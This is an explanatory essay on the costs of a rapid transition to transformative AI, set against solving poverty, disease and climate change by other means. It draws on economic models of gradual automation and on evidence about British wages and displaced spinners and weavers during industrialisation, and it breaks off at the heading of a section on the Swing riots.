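# The costs of a rapid transition to transformative AI, compared with solving poverty, disease and climate change by other means

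## What exactly is being compared?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Many people who want it to arrive soon expect it to end poverty, cure disease and cut greenhouse gas emissions. Critics who share those aims object that a fast transition would disrupt people's lives for years, and that governments, charities and companies could reach the same goals with methods they already know. Both sides can agree that the technology might eventually do a great deal of good, but they disagree about how fast it should arrive and what the world would do in the meantime.

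### What the terms mean

Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016, writing for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, adopts his definition and adds that the change must happen much faster than the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. A comparison of fast and slow arrivals has to drop that condition, because it makes "slower transformative AI" almost a contradiction.

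Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society. The more common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), refers to a machine that could perform any intellectual task that a human can. An AGI that nobody used would not change society, so economists look for transformative AI in economic statistics. One threshold that Brynjolfsson and colleagues list is growth in real output of at least 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age. The investor Vinod Khosla prefers to count tasks, and sets the threshold at 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. The economists object that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks that people did in 1800, and people moved on to other tasks.

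Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes something close to this as a "country of geniuses in a data center". In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain his phrase as millions of systems that match or exceed the world's brightest minds in virtually all cognitive work, each running 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Narrow AI does a limited set of tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

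As of December 2026, the best AI systems carry out long tasks on their own and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and more than a billion people use AI. But world output is growing far more slowly than 30 percent a year, so by that measure the transformation has not happened yet.

### Temporary harm, permanent loss and extinction

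A transition cost is harm that people suffer between the start of a large change and the point at which society has adjusted to it. This harm includes lost wages, illness, broken-up towns and political violence. Measuring it requires comparing how people fare with the counterfactual, which is how they would have fared if AI had come more slowly or not at all.

A transition cost is "temporary" here if society recovers from it, even if some of the people affected never do. For example, a clerk who loses her job at 55 and never finds another has borne a transition cost if the economy later recovers, perhaps with better jobs for her children.

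Some losses would outlast the adjustment. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, which Agrawal and colleagues summarise, labour's share of income approaches zero in the long run even where people keep some economic role. This is not a transition cost, because it persists after everyone has adjusted. Slowing AI down would postpone the decline and give governments time to rebuild their tax systems, but would not by itself make it smaller. The decline may not be a loss, since a tiny share of a vastly larger total can still be a decent wage, and much depends on who owns the machines. Restrepo's model also allows for transition costs, since the order in which machines take over tasks affects how much the adjustment hurts.

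The costs of a transition are separate from the risk of extinction, though the terms are easy to confuse. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord uses "transition risk", and Nick Bostrom "step risk", for the danger of an irrecoverable catastrophe that comes with the arrival of superintelligence. A transition cost is a loss that people bear even if everything turns out well. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at zero can still think that a fast transition would be bad to live through.

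### The argument in three premises

The critics' case, written out, has three premises:

1. A fast transition to transformative AI would cause serious harm for years.
2. The world can get the promised benefits by other means.
3. The world would in fact use those means.

The conclusion is that the promised benefits are not a good reason to hurry. It takes all three premises to get there.

If a fast transition did no serious harm, fast AI would be welcome even if vaccines and cash transfers could achieve the same results, because having two ways to solve a problem is better than having one. The evidence that it would do harm is partly historical. On one reading, the shifts to farming and later to factory production left most of the people who lived through them worse off.

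If instead only AI could deliver some of the benefits, a rapid transition might be worth the disruption. Critics would then have to show that the disruption does more damage than delay would, which is a different argument and harder to win.

The claim that the world would actually use the other means is the easiest to overlook. People go from "we could end poverty without AI" to "we will", but the record gives little support for that step. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, from November 2026, reports that progress against extreme poverty has practically stopped and, on business-as-usual assumptions, will probably reverse over the coming decade. This may only show that nobody is applying the known remedies on a large enough scale where the poorest people now live, not that the remedies fail, but those people remain poor in either case.

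Poor distribution also weakens the optimists' case for AI. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the human toll of delaying AI in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. One reader replied that cures for many of the worst diseases already exist, as does enough food and wealth for everyone, but the people who have them do not share them. If the reader is right, other means exist but go unused, and AI's benefits may go unshared for the same reason. Poor distribution therefore favours neither side until someone explains why it would hinder one approach more than the other.

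Even if all three premises hold, they can hold to different degrees, and the strength of the conclusion varies with them. For example, other means might achieve most of what AI could against poverty but much less of what it could in medicine, or they might achieve all of it twenty years later.

Even if the argument fails, there is a separate case for caution. Piper accepts that powerful AI could bring enormous benefits but still wants developers to move more slowly, for fear of a catastrophe with no recovery.

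Amodei and Bostrom both lean towards speed. Amodei has written at length about the cures and growth that powerful AI could bring. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. It takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we decide. *Full speed ahead*, by the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, answers both men and calls their accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances, though he mainly fears AI killing people rather than putting them out of work. Karl von Wendt's post *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* is closer to the argument above. It defends a middle course between an all-out race to AGI and a full stop. One sympathetic reader went further, claiming that safe narrow AI could deliver almost every specific thing people hope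 for from AGI, from regenerative medicine to better ways of cooling the planet.

### Four paths

| Path | What happens | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Fast transformative AI | AI remakes the economy within a few years | Institutions cope with the shock, and the gains reach the poor and the sick |
| Slower transformative AI | The same change takes decades | Governments or companies manage to hold the pace down |
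| Narrow AI only | Specialised tools spread, and nobody builds more powerful general systems | The tools prove good enough, and the limit holds |
| Non-AI policy | Governments and donors expand vaccination, cash transfers, clean energy and the like | Somebody pays, and keeps paying |

In the table, "fast" and "slower" describe how quickly society changes, not how quickly laboratories build new models. The economist Ben Jones, in work that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, argues that even with unlimited machine intelligence, society would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and people willing to adopt the results. A planner could also deliberately set the two speeds differently. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom argues that under many assumptions it would be better to advance quickly to AGI and then pause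 briefly before full deployment.

Narrow AI is harder to separate from general AI than it looks in the table. General-purpose systems are already in wide use, so "narrow AI only" now means halting their development while other AI work continues. Readers of Piper's post disagreed about how much such a halt would slow medicine. One thought it would have little effect, because the dangerous systems look like large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and medical AI does not. Another answered that stronger language models, if they behaved as intended, would themselves speed up medicine. The general systems of 2026 can do research-level mathematics, which makes the second reader's position look stronger. Narrow systems can also be dangerous. A third reader warned that a system merely as good with viral genomes as GPT-4, a language model from 2023, was with language would already threaten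 civilisation.

A government can follow several of these paths at once, for example by paying for malaria nets and licensing AI laboratories, and some policies help on more than one path. *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* describes replacing the long American drug-approval process with a prediction market, in which people bet on whether a new drug meets set standards of safety and benefit, while private insurers take on the liability. Whatever the merits of that scheme, faster approval would make new drugs available sooner, whether an AI or a human chemist designed them.

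Asking which of the four is best is therefore not much use. A more useful question is what changes when AI slows down and everything else responds as it really would. Roughly:

*Effect of slowing AI = transition costs avoided + extra results from other means − benefits that arrive later*

A model that includes extinction has an additional term for any change in extinction risk. Every term is a difference between two possible worlds, and people who argue about AI often get these differences wrong.

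Suppose a treatment would arrive in 2035 with fast AI, in 2040 with slower AI, and in 2060 if human researchers had to find it without AI. Slowing AI would then delay the treatment by five years, while never building the AI would delay it by 25. A supporter of fast AI who cites the 25-year delay as an argument against a modest slowdown overstates the slowdown's effect fivefold.

Critics can make a similar mistake with the alternatives. Malaria nets count as a benefit of slowing AI only if the slowdown leads people to hand out more of them. Nets that donors would hand out anyway still affect the comparison, because they leave fewer deaths for AI to prevent and so reduce the harm done by delay.

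### How large the problems are

About 61 million people died in 2023, the latest year for which the World Health Organization has estimates (*The top 10 causes of death*, WHO 2026). That is roughly 167,000 a day, somewhat more than the 150,000 that Piper uses. The ten leading causes, including heart disease, stroke and lung disease, accounted for 33 million of the deaths. Faster medical progress could save at most about 167,000 lives a day. Piper calls nearly all of these deaths preventable "in some sense", given sufficiently advanced medicine, but nobody knows how soon any AI could supply it.

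The World Bank (2026) sets the extreme poverty line at $3.00 per person per day, adjusted for prices in each country. The World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* explains that the line reflects how the poorest countries define poverty. In 2024 about 824 million people, or 10.1 percent of the world, lived below it, and the Bank projects 9.8 percent for 2026. A later Bank report puts the number at 811 million, according to Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), a Peruvian news item. Small changes in these numbers deserve little weight. In March the Bank's estimate for 2024 was still 847 million, and it fell mainly because a new household survey in South Asia replaced an extrapolation.

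The long-term fall in extreme poverty is far larger than any such revision. The share of people below the line was about 60 percent in 1950, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. But those still below it are very poor, consuming $1.95 a day on average, compared with $22 for the average person worldwide.

Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 had the same warming effect as 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to UN Environment Programme figures reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). That is level with 2024, within the uncertainty of the estimates. Growth has slowed from an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent since 2016. In the agency's most favourable scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then declines. That would require cutting emissions by 18 percent by 2030 and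 45 percent by 2035, and removing more carbon dioxide from the air. Even if countries kept all their current pledges, emissions would fall by 5 to 8 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035.

A year's delay does a different kind of harm in each field. The roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty are largely the same people from one year to the next, and help that comes late still reaches those who are alive. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted in a year stays in the air for centuries, though later technology might remove some of it. Deaths cannot be reversed, so a strong case for speed has to rest mostly on medicine.

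## Why would the speed of the change matter, if the end point is the same?

If machines will eventually do all the work of an occupation, a slower change will not save the jobs, but it can spare many workers from being laid off. Every occupation loses workers each year to retirement and ordinary job changes, and employers who want fewer staff can leave those posts empty. If the work disappears faster than people leave, some workers will be laid off.

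Economists use "displacement" to mean the loss of a job because the work is automated, moved elsewhere or no longer wanted. Gradualism is the policy of spreading a beneficial change over more years to reduce the harm of adjusting to it.

### What retirement and job changes can absorb

Suppose an occupation of 1 million people shrinks to nothing in a straight line over T years, while 5 percent of those remaining leave by choice each year. It employs half a million people on average, so an average of about 25,000 leave by choice each year. Over the T years, they add up to 0.05 × T / 2 of the original workforce.

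| Years until the occupation is gone | Leave by choice | Forced out | Forced out per year, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500,000 (50%) | 500,000 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 250,000 (25%) | 750,000 | 75,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 (10%) | 900,000 | 225,000 |

Cutting the period from 20 years to 4 nearly doubles the number of forced exits, from 500,000 to 900,000. The number per year rises ninefold, so many more people are looking for work at once.

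Workers who lose their jobs also need time to retrain. A dismissed clerk might have to study for two years to qualify for a comparable job, while still paying rent. Borrowing against her future wages would solve the problem, but few banks lend against a job the applicant does not have yet. Economists call such obstacles adjustment frictions, meaning anything that stops people moving quickly and cheaply to new work.

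Faster automation makes it harder for displaced workers to find new jobs, because more of them need retraining at once. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models this by holding the final amount of automation fixed and varying only the speed. In the model, displaced workers enter a retraining system with limited capacity. The flow of newly displaced people peaks at *i* × *k* / 4, where *i* is the share of tasks that machines eventually take over and *k* is the speed of adoption, so doubling the speed doubles the peak but leaves the total unchanged. As the queue for retraining lengthens and wages fall in the jobs people are retraining for, some leave the workforce permanently.

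Two economies with identical machines can thus end up in different places, because the faster one has permanently fewer people in work. This result assumes that people who give up never come back, which is harsher than real life. The best speed in the model is slower than the market's, because each firm ignores how its layoffs lengthen the queue for everyone else. But the best speed is faster for a country that can retrain more people.

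A slower pace may also help people learn what a technology does. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this learning as coming partly from using the technology on a larger scale and partly from the passage of time, with a regulator who does not know how the learning works. It shows that a cap on how fast the technology may grow, adjusted along the way, gives the best guarantee against the worst case, and the argument would apply even if nobody lost a job.

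### A temporary tax on the new technology

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) examines whether a government should slow the spread of a technology that will eventually benefit everyone. It models the economy as a set of islands, each representing a type of job or part of an industry. At first, every island pays the same wage. Then a machine arrives on some islands that can make the same product as the workers there, and it gets cheaper every year.

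Wages on the disrupted islands fall to the cost of the machine, because no employer will pay a person more than that. Wages on the other islands rise, and each year a fixed fraction of the workers on the disrupted islands manage to move there. In the long run everyone is better off, so all the harm in the model occurs during the transition.

A tax on the machine props up the pay of the people still stuck. If the machine does an hour's work for $15, a 10 percent tax lets a worker earn $16.50. The tax also makes production less efficient, but a small one does little damage, since it deters only those uses in which the machine was barely cheaper than a person. The damage grows roughly with the square of the tax, so a small tax can be worth having where a large one is not. Roughly, the best rate is:

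*Tax rate = (wages of workers still in disrupted jobs ÷ spending on the technology) × (extra value of a dollar to those workers, compared with the average person) × (percentage fall in their wages when use of the technology rises by 1 percent)*

The full formula sums these terms over all jobs, including those whose pay the technology raises. The tax gradually falls to zero because eventually nobody remains in the disrupted jobs to benefit from it.

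Lehr and Restrepo fitted the model to measured earnings losses in two groups of Americans: people in routine clerical, sales, production and transport jobs from 1985, and factory workers facing Chinese imports from 1991. They estimate that only 2.7 percent of the disrupted routine workers moved to unaffected work each year. Retirement adds another 2 percent, for a total close to the 5 percent in the example above. They estimate that 1.8 percent of the factory workers moved each year.

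The tax rates they recommend vary even within their August 2024 draft. The introduction gives a tax on automation of 7.5 to 10 percent over 1985–1995. The detailed results give an initial 7 to 16 percent, depending on how well households can save, borrow and share risks. The corresponding ranges for Chinese imports are 5 to 10 percent and 6 to 15 percent. If workers can save, the best policy is to keep the technology out entirely for about five years, which amounts to announcing it in advance and letting people prepare.

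Without a tax, automation cost the disrupted routine workers, about 28 percent of the workforce, the equivalent of 1 to 3 percent of their lifetime consumption, while everyone else gained 8 percent. The best tax improves the disrupted workers' outcome by 2 to 4 percentage points and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points. Weighted by the number of people in each group, these effects roughly cancel. The case for the tax therefore rests on the judgement that a dollar is worth more to people whose wages have fallen. If the government could identify those people and pay them directly, Lehr and Restrepo would not tax the technology at all.

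### Colombia's trade reform of 1990

Lehr and Restrepo also apply the model to Colombia's decision about how quickly to open its economy to imports. Before 1990, Colombia's tariffs on manufactured imports averaged 40 percent, and effective protection, which includes other barriers and surcharges, reached 75 percent. President César Gaviria's government first planned to open the economy gradually, but then made most of the change in two years. By 1992, tariffs were about 13 percent and effective protection about 25 percent in most industries. Imports rose from 10 percent of national output in 1989 to 15 percent in 1993.

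In the model, about 3 percent of workers in the formerly protected industries moved to other work each year. At that rate, the best policy would still have cut protection sharply at once, but would have left about a quarter of it in place in 2000. A reform as abrupt as the real one makes sense only if 20 percent of the affected workers can move each year, several times the rate in any of the three cases.

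The reform displaced 3.4 percent of the workforce. These workers lost the equivalent of 10 to 12 percent of their consumption, while other workers gained 2.4 percent. A slower reform would have reduced the displaced workers' losses by only 1 to 2 percentage points, and would have left everyone else worse off by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Most of the harm came from the change itself, and better timing would have prevented perhaps a sixth of it.

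The government had reasons to hurry that the model leaves out. Officials feared that firms would not restructure if they doubted the reform would last, and that opponents would stop it halfway. A gradual plan has to survive several elections, so a government that cannot promise to finish it may do better to move fast. Any plan to phase in AI over decades would have the same problem.

### Firms and workers who cannot borrow

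Lehr and Restrepo treat slowing automation as a way to share gains while giving up some output. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) argue that firms automate too fast even by the standards of a government that does not care about equality.

Lehr and Restrepo's argument depends on the timing of the gains from automation, which arrive gradually because output rises as displaced workers find other jobs. A firm weighs those later gains against present costs using the returns its shareholders expect. If they want 5 percent a year, the firm will give up $100 today for $111 in two years. A displaced worker whose income has dropped, and who expects it to recover, would much rather have the $100 now. If she could borrow, she and the shareholders would weigh present against future money at the same interest rate. But she can't, so firms automate at a pace that suits people with savings.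 Few displaced workers have much saved. The median American household had $1,714 in liquid wealth in 2010, according to figures the paper cites.

In Beraja and Zorzi's calibrated model, the best policy is to slow automation to half its speed or less while workers are moving to other jobs, and to stop intervening afterwards. Total output falls, but welfare rises by the equivalent of about 4 percent of consumption, or 6 percent if the government also values equality. Paying each displaced worker $10,000 achieves less, though it works well combined with a slowdown. The model's benchmark version assumes that unemployment lasts three months on average and that workers leave automated jobs faster than they really do. Less optimistic assumptions strengthen the case for slowing down.

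These gains are much larger than any in Lehr and Restrepo's model, where firms use a machine only when it pays for itself at once. Beraja and Zorzi's result depends on automation being an investment that costs money now and pays later. Factory robots fit that description well. AI rented by the month fits it less well, although reorganising a company around the AI is certainly an investment.

### The case against slowing down

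Delay postpones the gains for everyone, including people whose jobs were never in danger. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that if the technologies had improved 50 percent more slowly, with no taxes in place, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower in the case of routine job automation and 0.05 percent lower in the case of Chinese imports. Slower progress protects the same workers as a tax, but it makes every use of the technology more expensive and raises no revenue to hand out. With the best tax in place, faster progress is always beneficial in their model.

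So the leading formal argument for gradualism supports slowing the use of a technology but counts against slowing its invention. Someone who wants AI laboratories to stop or slow their research needs a different argument, such as the danger of accidents or doubt that any government would impose the tax.

The same two economists are more sceptical of gradualism about AI. *The Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) models a single company selling an AI that can replace workers at half their cost, and applies the model to each of 525 American occupations. A profit-maximising company charges about 32 percent above cost at first, which slows the spread of AI much as a tax would, except that the money goes to shareholders. A company that cared about general welfare would charge only about 15 percent above cost. Protecting low-paid jobs does little for the poor, because low-paid workers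 often live with better-paid ones; the average cashier's household, for example, is at the 42nd percentile of income.

Lehr and Restrepo make an exception for the very short run, when a company that cares about stable wages might hold back. Their conclusion also depends on assuming a monopoly, and they find that concerns about displaced workers matter more when several companies compete. Restrepo sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, one of the companies whose pricing the paper discusses.

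Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, who study taxes on robots and trade as a way to reduce lasting inequality, offer another reason to keep such taxes low. Their formulas produce smaller taxes as automation becomes widespread. Lehr and Restrepo explain that the cost of discouraging a technology grows with the amount of it in use, but the benefit to displaced workers does not grow as much. A tax that makes sense while AI does 2 percent of the work may therefore be a poor idea once AI does half.

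A slow decline can also draw new people into a trade that is disappearing. If the decline in the earlier example took 40 years, people would leave faster than the jobs disappeared for the first 20, so employers would hire 250,000 newcomers to fill the gaps. In the last 20 years, employers would have to dismiss 250,000 people. That is half as many dismissals as in the 20-year case, but the newcomers might otherwise have learned a more durable trade.

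Taxes on automation can have a similar effect, because they keep pay higher in jobs that will eventually be automated, which gives workers less reason to leave. When Lehr and Restrepo let workers in their model choose how hard to look for other work, the optimal tax falls faster, and in some versions of the model it becomes a subsidy by 2020.

*Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) adds age to the retraining model. Older workers complete retraining less often and give up more readily, so fast adoption does more harm in an older population. But because the workforce is aging, a country that waits will have older workers to retrain. Beyond some point, earlier adoption may therefore be better than delay, though with figures typical of rich countries this holds only under demanding conditions.

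### Does any of this apply to AI that can do most work?

Each of the changes behind these numbers affected only some jobs. Automation disrupted about 28 percent of American jobs in Lehr and Restrepo's estimates, Chinese imports 1.6 percent and Colombia's reform 3.4 percent. Displaced workers moved slowly, but they had other jobs to move to, and wages in those jobs were rising. Transformative AI could differ from these cases in several ways.

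The change might arrive in jumps. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, models an economy in which people and AI systems form competing firms. How well a firm's members coordinate limits its size. In the paper's worked example, coordination is a score *c*, and the most productive size is 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1. A score of 0.75 gives a firm of 6, and 0.99 gives one of 174. At a score of 1, a larger firm is always more productive. Steady improvement in AI can therefore have little effect on the structure of the economy for years and then transform it.

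Jobs disappear gradually when AI replaces people inside firms that also employ humans, but suddenly when firms made up of AI outcompete human ones. When an employer closes, almost none of the job losses can be absorbed by workers retiring, and a tax meant to smooth the change would have to be in place beforehand. Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts. They judge that AI systems in 2026 still coordinate rather poorly, which would help explain why such capable systems have changed the economy so little.

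A rapid transition could also reduce demand across the economy. When one occupation disappears, its members spend less, with little effect on other industries, but if a large share of workers lose income together, companies in every industry lose customers. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) describes a spiral in which firms respond to weak sales by automating more to cut costs, which weakens sales further. The danger is greater if well-paid office workers lose income first, because the top fifth of American earners account for an estimated 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending.

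In Chen's model, the outcome depends on whether new kinds of work appear fast enough to make up for the jobs lost. If they do, labour's share of income holds up. If they fall somewhat short, labour's share declines and then settles. If AI improves faster than a critical rate and governments do nothing, it collapses. Chen calls this a stress test and does not predict a crisis. The critical rate deserves little weight, because in the proof as written a stronger displacement effect makes the economy more stable, which contradicts the conclusion. A spiral of job losses and falling spending is still a reasonable worry, but the model's worst case assumes that governments and central banks don't use the tools they have to support spending.

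In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026) find much less disruption. In their model, AI has to learn from data that workers generate, so people remain useful even as it improves. They simulate extreme changes over 20 years, including a 90 percent fall in the cost of adopting AI and a ninefold rise in the number of tasks exposed to it. Long-run unemployment stays below 6.5 percent, mainly because workers retrain.

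The model's estimates come from American firms that took up AI in 2021 and 2022, before the current kind of system was in wide use. Wages for exposed workers at those firms grew 2 to 3 percent faster than their colleagues' wages, but at firms that were shrinking, exposed workers lost roughly 6 to 7 percent. It is disputed whether people will stay this useful to AI, since systems can now learn some skills, such as mathematics, by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. Low unemployment after 20 years, the slow case in the attrition example, is also weak evidence about a transition that takes four.

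If AI did take over most work, some arguments for gradualism would get stronger. Lehr and Restrepo think an important reason to go slowly is the crowding that occurs when many workers retrain at once. They leave this out of their calculations, but it would be far worse with half the workforce looking for new jobs. Their reason for preferring a tax on technology to a more generous welfare system would get weaker, because it depends on only a minority of workers losing out, so that general benefits would mostly go to people who don't need them.

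Retraining is the weakest argument for a slower transition, because it depends on displaced workers having other jobs to move to. A clerk who spends two years qualifying for a new job gains little if AI takes over that job the following year. A slower transition would still give her more years of wages, and give the government more time to arrange an income for her that does not depend on a job.

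## What did earlier economy-wide changes do to the people who lived through them?

David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, argued in 2026 that the agricultural and industrial revolutions harmed the vast majority of the people they first affected, though he accepts that later generations gained a great deal. He thinks optimists who cite the long record of technological progress overlook the transition itself, which people alive today would have to live through.

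Manheim makes exceptions for vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control, which did good from the start, and arguably for refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles. He thinks this is because they help people directly, whereas technologies that change how people produce or coordinate tend to benefit the powerful in ways that harm others. The harm can also come late. Farming first brought more food, and factories first brought jobs and cheap goods, so Manheim puts little weight on the fact that AI has not yet done much damage to employment.

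The explanation is incomplete, because refrigerators and washing machines also put ice cutters and laundresses out of work, though far more people gained than lost. Whether a new technology does net harm at first therefore depends partly on how many people it hurts and how many it helps. Historians have enough records to attempt that count for Britain between about 1770 and 1850.

### Did British wages stagnate?

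The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) calculated in *Engels' pause* that British output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose only 12 percent. Real wages did not rise at all between 1800 and 1830. Allen named this lag in wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of industrial Manchester in 1845. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent.

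Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital. The new industries needed machines, and their workers needed houses and streets. Employers could not easily substitute workers for machines, or machines for workers, so every addition to the workforce required more investment. The return on capital rose from about 10 percent a year to over 20. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved and invested about a fifth of their profits. In his account, the profits made during the pause financed the growth that ended it. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the technology, and from then on wages rose with output.

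The 12 percent comes from Charles Feinstein's work. Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, also adjusted earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, is far more optimistic. He used building workers' pay and found that real wages showed no trend before 1800 but rose quickly afterwards. If Clark is right, workers gained more from industrialisation than capitalists did.

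The two differ mostly because they use different prices to work out what a wage could buy. In *Pessimism preserved* (2007), Allen built a new price index from what he considered the best parts of each and got a result close to Feinstein's. In *Unreal wages?* (2019), Humphries and Weisdorf looked instead at workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a labourer worked. They conclude that series based on day wages understate incomes during industrialisation. However, people were also working more days, so some of the extra income was payment for lost leisure.

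Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compares these estimates and revises the one for output:

| Estimate | Change from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Real earnings, Feinstein | +12% |
| Real earnings, Feinstein's wages with Allen's price index | +18% |
| Real earnings, Humphries and Weisdorf | +35% |
| Real earnings, Clark | +46.5% |
| Output per worker, Allen | +46% |
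| Output per worker, Crafts | +38% |

Crafts prefers the lower wage figures but disagrees with Allen about who got the rest of the gains. If a mill owner pays the same wage while the price of cloth halves, that wage buys twice as much cloth, but his workers gain little because they spend most of their money on food and rent. Crafts finds that wages roughly kept up with output when measured by the prices of what Britain produced. In this account, labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44 percent. Profits grew at the expense of landlords, and part of the gain from cheaper cloth went to foreign buyers of British exports.

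The average wage is no lower in 1840 than in 1780 in any of these series. If industrialisation harmed most of the people it first affected, it must have done so in ways that average pay doesn't measure, or by making wages grow less than they otherwise would have.

### Population, war and food prices

Much else was happening in Britain at the time, above all very fast population growth. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, estimate that before 1760 the English population could grow by only 0.4 percent a year without pushing real wages down. After 1760, faster technological progress raised this limit to 1.5 percent. But people began to marry younger and fewer died in epidemics, and by the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 population growth had reached the new limit of about 1.5 percent a year.

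Without these population shocks, real wages in their model would have grown by 1.15 percent a year between 1780 and 1840 rather than 0.15 percent, and so almost doubled instead of rising by about 9 percent. With the shocks but without the industrial revolution, wages would have fallen to 12 percent of their 1780 level. Crafts and Mills call that unrealistic, because birth and death rates would have changed long before wages fell that far. The model also leaves out any effect of population on invention. Its results still suggest that technology kept wages up in these decades and that population growth held them down.

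Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, reach a similar conclusion with data going back to 1250. They use the collapse in population after the Black Death to estimate how strongly wages respond to the number of workers. They attribute Engels' pause to population growth and reject the common idea that capital took most of the gains. Allen partly agrees, because the pause disappears when he removes population growth from his model. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so he thinks population growth held wages down only while capital was scarce.

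Fewer people died in epidemics partly because vaccination nearly eliminated smallpox. Vaccination is Manheim's best example of a technology that did good at once. By keeping more people alive, it probably also helped to hold down wages in his main example of a technology that did not, though it was still very good for the children who survived. A low average wage is a poor measure of harm when it is low partly because more people survived.

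War and bad harvests also raised food prices at the start of the nineteenth century, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. Allen's model leaves all this out and still reproduces the path of wages, so he infers that these events may have been incidental. His result shows that wage growth could have paused without them, but it doesn't rule out that they did harm. Wages did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830, a period that includes the worst of the war and the first years of the 1815 Corn Law.

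### Spinners and weavers

The clearest damage was to people whose trades were taken over by machines. Before industrialisation, women all over Britain spun wool, cotton and flax at home, often in seasons when farms had no work for them. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 percent of the population. Over the next sixty years, machines raised output per spinner more than a hundredfold. The new textile factories employed less than 1 percent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

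No national unemployment figures exist for the period, so Schneider relies on what people wrote about local work. The traveller Arthur Young found that women had work almost everywhere around 1770, and that they were spinning in more than half the places for which he gave information. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes about women's work. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work and 14 percent reported none. Among the places that appear in both sources, over 40 percent had spinning in Young's time and none had it by 1834.

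Several parishes replying to a commission on poor relief brought up the loss of spinning without being asked, although parishes may have had reasons to stress how little work there was, and farming had troubles of its own by then. A survey of the poor in 1797, almost thirty years after the first water-powered mills, found only a handful of places where women were short of work. Manufacturers mechanised cotton before wool and flax, so for decades nothing seemed wrong to many of the women who eventually lost their income.

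Handloom weavers, most of them men, prospered before they became poor. Spinning machines produced so much cheap yarn that demand for weavers grew, and their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, according to figures that Crafts cites. Their numbers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Allen (2021) points out in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* that high pay also gave inventors a reason to perfect the power loom. By 1830 weavers' pay had fallen back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers remained.

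From 1820 to 1850 the trade shrank by about 5.6 percent a year, close to the 5 percent of workers who leave by choice each year in the earlier example of a dying occupation. Retirement and ordinary job changes might therefore have absorbed most of the decline. The weavers were destitute anyway, because the power loom pushed down the price of every weaver's cloth long before it replaced most of them. Losing jobs gradually does little to protect workers if their wages collapse at the start.

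Displaced weavers took up making stockings and machine lace, because a knitting frame was easy to learn, and their arrival pushed down pay in those trades too. Women who made lace by hand on pillows did worse still. They could make five meshes a minute at the start of the century, while the steam-powered machines of the 1850s made 40,000. The price of plain lace fell from 100 shillings a square yard to sixpence, and eventually even the poorest women gave up the work. The men who ran the lace machines, by contrast, formed a union and earned good wages.

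The stocking knitters stayed poor until steam-powered factories replaced their hand frames, starting in the 1850s. Allen says that the average wage of hand workers in general also did not rise until factories had replaced the old trades. This complicates the use of the weavers as an argument for a slow transition. Their transition took about half a century, and for much of that time people kept working at a trade that could no longer support them. A faster change would have put more of them out of work at once, but it might also have spared some of their children from learning the trade.

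### The Swing riots

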